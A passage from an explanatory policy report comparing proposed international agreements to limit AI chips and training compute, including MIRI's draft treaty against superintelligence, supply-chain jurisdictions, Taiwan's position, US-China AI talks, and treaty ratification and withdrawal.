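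Belfield acknowledges three other problems. The agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, though American export controls already do that. Like the NPT, it would divide countries into those with the technology and those that must ask for it, which could anger large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China would probably see it as hostile, though Belfield argues that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips if it accepted the inspections. He still expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

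### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. Members of its technical governance team drafted a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

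The United States and China would run the 2025 agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under it would keep the records and coordinate inspections. These are the main clauses that would affect companies:

| Article | Duty on the state | Duty on the firm after the state legislates |
|---|---|---|
| I | Prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence | Do not try to build it |
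| IV | Ban training runs above 10^24 operations | Do not start one |
| IV | Report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they begin | Hand over the code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| V | Within 120 days, put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities | Move the chips if necessary, list them by serial number and admit inspectors |
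| V | Give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips | Do not ship until the technical body approves |
| V | Supervise the destruction of old chips | Do not scrap or resell parts without permission |

The threshold for Article IV's ban is one-hundredth of the one in California's law on AI developers. In August 2025, the ban's threshold was already below the computing power used for some leading models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Companies could keep running existing models, but only in monitored facilities.

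The 16-chip limit is meant to make cheating slow. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

Each country would need a law that made the banned training a crime, required companies to register and move their chips, and let foreign inspectors into private buildings. Scher and colleagues cite the law Congress passed to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention as an American precedent. They suggest that the government could take over chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, but it would have to compensate the owners. American data centres hold hundreds of billions of dollars of AI chips, so even a partial takeover would be very expensive.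 The agreement would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, which would raise free speech questions in the United States.

Under Article I, only parties to the agreement could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would first use export controls and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, parties could disrupt the work by other means, presumably including sabotage or force, since Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against weapons programmes. Belfield's agreement would only cut off chip sales to such a country.

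Whether these measures are proportionate depends mostly on how likely and how near the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that the halt must be worldwide because a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone. A government that thinks the chance is far smaller, or that safety research will keep up, has little reason to accept foreign inspectors and a ban on its leading companies' main activity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

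### Whose laws would cover the chips?

Very few countries would have to legislate to cover most new AI chips:

| Step | Leading companies | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung well behind | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
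| Other chipmaking tools and materials | Tokyo Electron, Hoya, Applied Materials | Japan, United States |

Belfield names the same five jurisdictions (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan). Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

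The five would have different roles. The Netherlands and Japan can use their laws to stop someone from equipping a new chip factory, but not to track the finished chips that leave an existing one. A chip registry depends mainly on American and Taiwanese companies. The Netherlands might also need the EU to join the treaty or authorise it to join, because trade policy is largely an EU responsibility.

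The main gap is China, where Huawei designs AI chips and domestic foundries make them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200s they could buy under licence because they were building up their own chip industry. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but he was defending American policy and had a reason to play down their progress. If China's chip industry catches up, a treaty without China will cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

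A treaty covering cloud providers would need many more members than one covering only chipmakers. A developer in Brazil can rent chips in Malaysia from a company based in Singapore, and only Malaysia can readily send inspectors to the building. The supplier countries could make certification a condition of future sales, but this would not cover chips already in place. Members would therefore have to include China, most EU countries, Britain, India, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, which host large data centres or are building them. With a threshold as low as 16 chips, almost every country with a university would have to join.

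### Taiwan's place

Most multilateral treaties are open only to states. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects when Taiwan tries to join anything as a state. Since 1971, when the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, Taiwan has been outside nearly all new UN treaties. A chip treaty without a commitment from Taiwan would leave out most of the world's advanced chip production, except where American law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule.

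Negotiators could write the treaty so that members need not be states. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part in a Pacific tuna treaty as a "fishing entity". China tolerated both arrangements, but it might not tolerate a similar one in a treaty about chips, which both governments regard as vital to their security.

A side agreement is another option. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan has said it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, though it is not treated as a party. Scher and colleagues would like Taiwan to make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections. But China would sit on the council that approves surprise inspections and could send its own inspectors. Taiwan's government is unlikely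 to let Chinese officials inspect TSMC's factories, so it would probably insist on inspectors from elsewhere.

A soft-law body could avoid much of this by admitting Taiwan as a jurisdiction, as the FATF's Asia-Pacific body does, but the order of joining could matter a lot. Taiwan was a founding member of that body in 1997, and China joined in 2009. If China were a founding member of a body that decided by consensus, it could keep Taiwan out.

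Taiwan can also write a treaty's rules into its own law without joining the treaty. Its export controls already follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, although it is not a member. The drawback is that other governments would have written the rules for its most important industry.

### Washington and Beijing

Unlike the MIRI draft, a treaty based on Belfield's model could start without China. The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything that would put duties on companies.

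In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

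Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. According to Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month.

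Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. His administration seems unlikely to negotiate a treaty that would let China inspect American data centres or oblige the United States to sell chips to countries that met an international standard.

Even the warning channel would need national rules for companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. California law requires developers to report to the state, but Congress has passed no general equivalent. A federal reporting law would be a modest step, and it would be useful under any later agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National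 Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the current US-China relationship could support.

### Promises between rivals

The best argument for a treaty is that neither the United States nor China wants to restrain its companies alone, and a treaty makes each country's restraint depend on the other's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even an American president who believed the technology was dangerous could therefore decide that stopping alone would achieve little.

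If one side seriously breached a bilateral treaty, the other could suspend its own obligations. That right is of little use in a treaty against bribery, but it is a real threat in one that limits training. If American companies secretly trained a larger model than the treaty allowed, China could let its companies do the same, and the United States would lose the limit on Chinese training it had bargained for. But this threat deters cheating only if the other side is likely to find out.

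A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a site that the government would prefer them not to see, and oblige the government to pass a law requiring the owner to admit them. FATF assessors, by contrast, visit by arrangement and rely heavily on evidence the government gives them. Governments have been slow to accept treaty inspections. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to inspections held up arms-control agreements, and early agreements relied on satellites and other surveillance from outside. Companies may resist too. Belfield notes that American pharmaceutical firms lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

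Unlike a FATF-style standard, a treaty could also bind the countries that sell chips, by giving compliant countries a legal right to buy. The NPT has a similar clause, Article IV, in which parties promise to facilitate trade in peaceful nuclear technology. The agreement Belfield describes would permit sales to certified countries but not require them. Requiring sales would make the agreement more attractive to buyers but harder for the United States to accept.

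### Ratification, amendment and exit

A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. That treaty also cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not, so it is still not in force thirty years after it was signed. A chip treaty would need a similar condition, because the Netherlands would not want to restrict ASML before Japan had restricted its own toolmakers. Any country on the list could then stop the treaty from taking effect.

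An American president can avoid the two-thirds vote by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as presidents have done for many trade agreements. The export restrictions in Belfield's plan might not need congressional approval at all, because BIS already has much of the necessary power. The duties on data centres and developers would still need legislation.

The longer a treaty takes to enter into force, the more capable the models that developers could train within its computing limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The Chemical Weapons Convention took a little over four years from signature to entry into force. At the estimated rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) in four years. A run of 10^24 operations, just within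 the limit, could then produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations today.

For this reason, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body lower the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. This is much faster than ratifying an amendment, but either country could still veto the change and leave the threshold out of date. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow the progress itself, but they would also be the hardest part to verify.

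Countries can also withdraw from a treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. A country that left a chip treaty could start a banned training run immediately, because it would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their draft would gather chips into known facilities, partly so that other countries could monitor them and disable them if necessary. Destroying existing chips would give more warning, but it would also end the legitimate services that run on them.

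### Soft standards first

Governments can use more than one of these forms. OECD countries agreed on a non-binding text against foreign bribery three years before their treaty. Trade in dangerous chemicals is a closer parallel. From 1989, two UN bodies ran a voluntary system under which exporting countries blocked shipments of certain banned or restricted pesticides and industrial chemicals unless the importing country had consented. Governments turned this system into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998, and it took effect in 2004. By then, officials in many countries had spent years using the forms and lists that the treaty made compulsory.

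Compute could follow a similar path. Under either form of agreement, countries would need common definitions of an advanced chip, identification numbers for chips, records of who rents them and a regulator with power to check. National statutes would impose the duties on chip companies and cloud providers, and a later treaty could rely on the same statutes. That might avoid a gap like the one after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, when American factories had no duty to report for almost three years.

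Both proposals are gradual. Belfield would begin with national laws and cooperation between government AI safety institutes, then create the agency, and only later tie chip exports to the agency's findings. The IAEA also developed gradually; it was founded in 1957 but did not settle its standard agreement for NPT inspections until the early 1970s. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building between governments and move to the full halt later.

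If governments start with a non-binding standard, they may stop there. The FATF has not become a treaty organisation in 37 years, and ministers who can point to a working standard may see no need for a difficult ratification. A treaty could also come too late. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen and secret state facilities may appear, all of which would make inspection harder.

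The five supplier jurisdictions could agree on a chip registry sooner without China, but they would then be asking China to join a system that its rivals had designed partly to restrict it. If the United States and China started with incident reporting instead, they would gain some practice in exchanging information, but chipmakers and cloud providers would at first have no new duties towards their customers.
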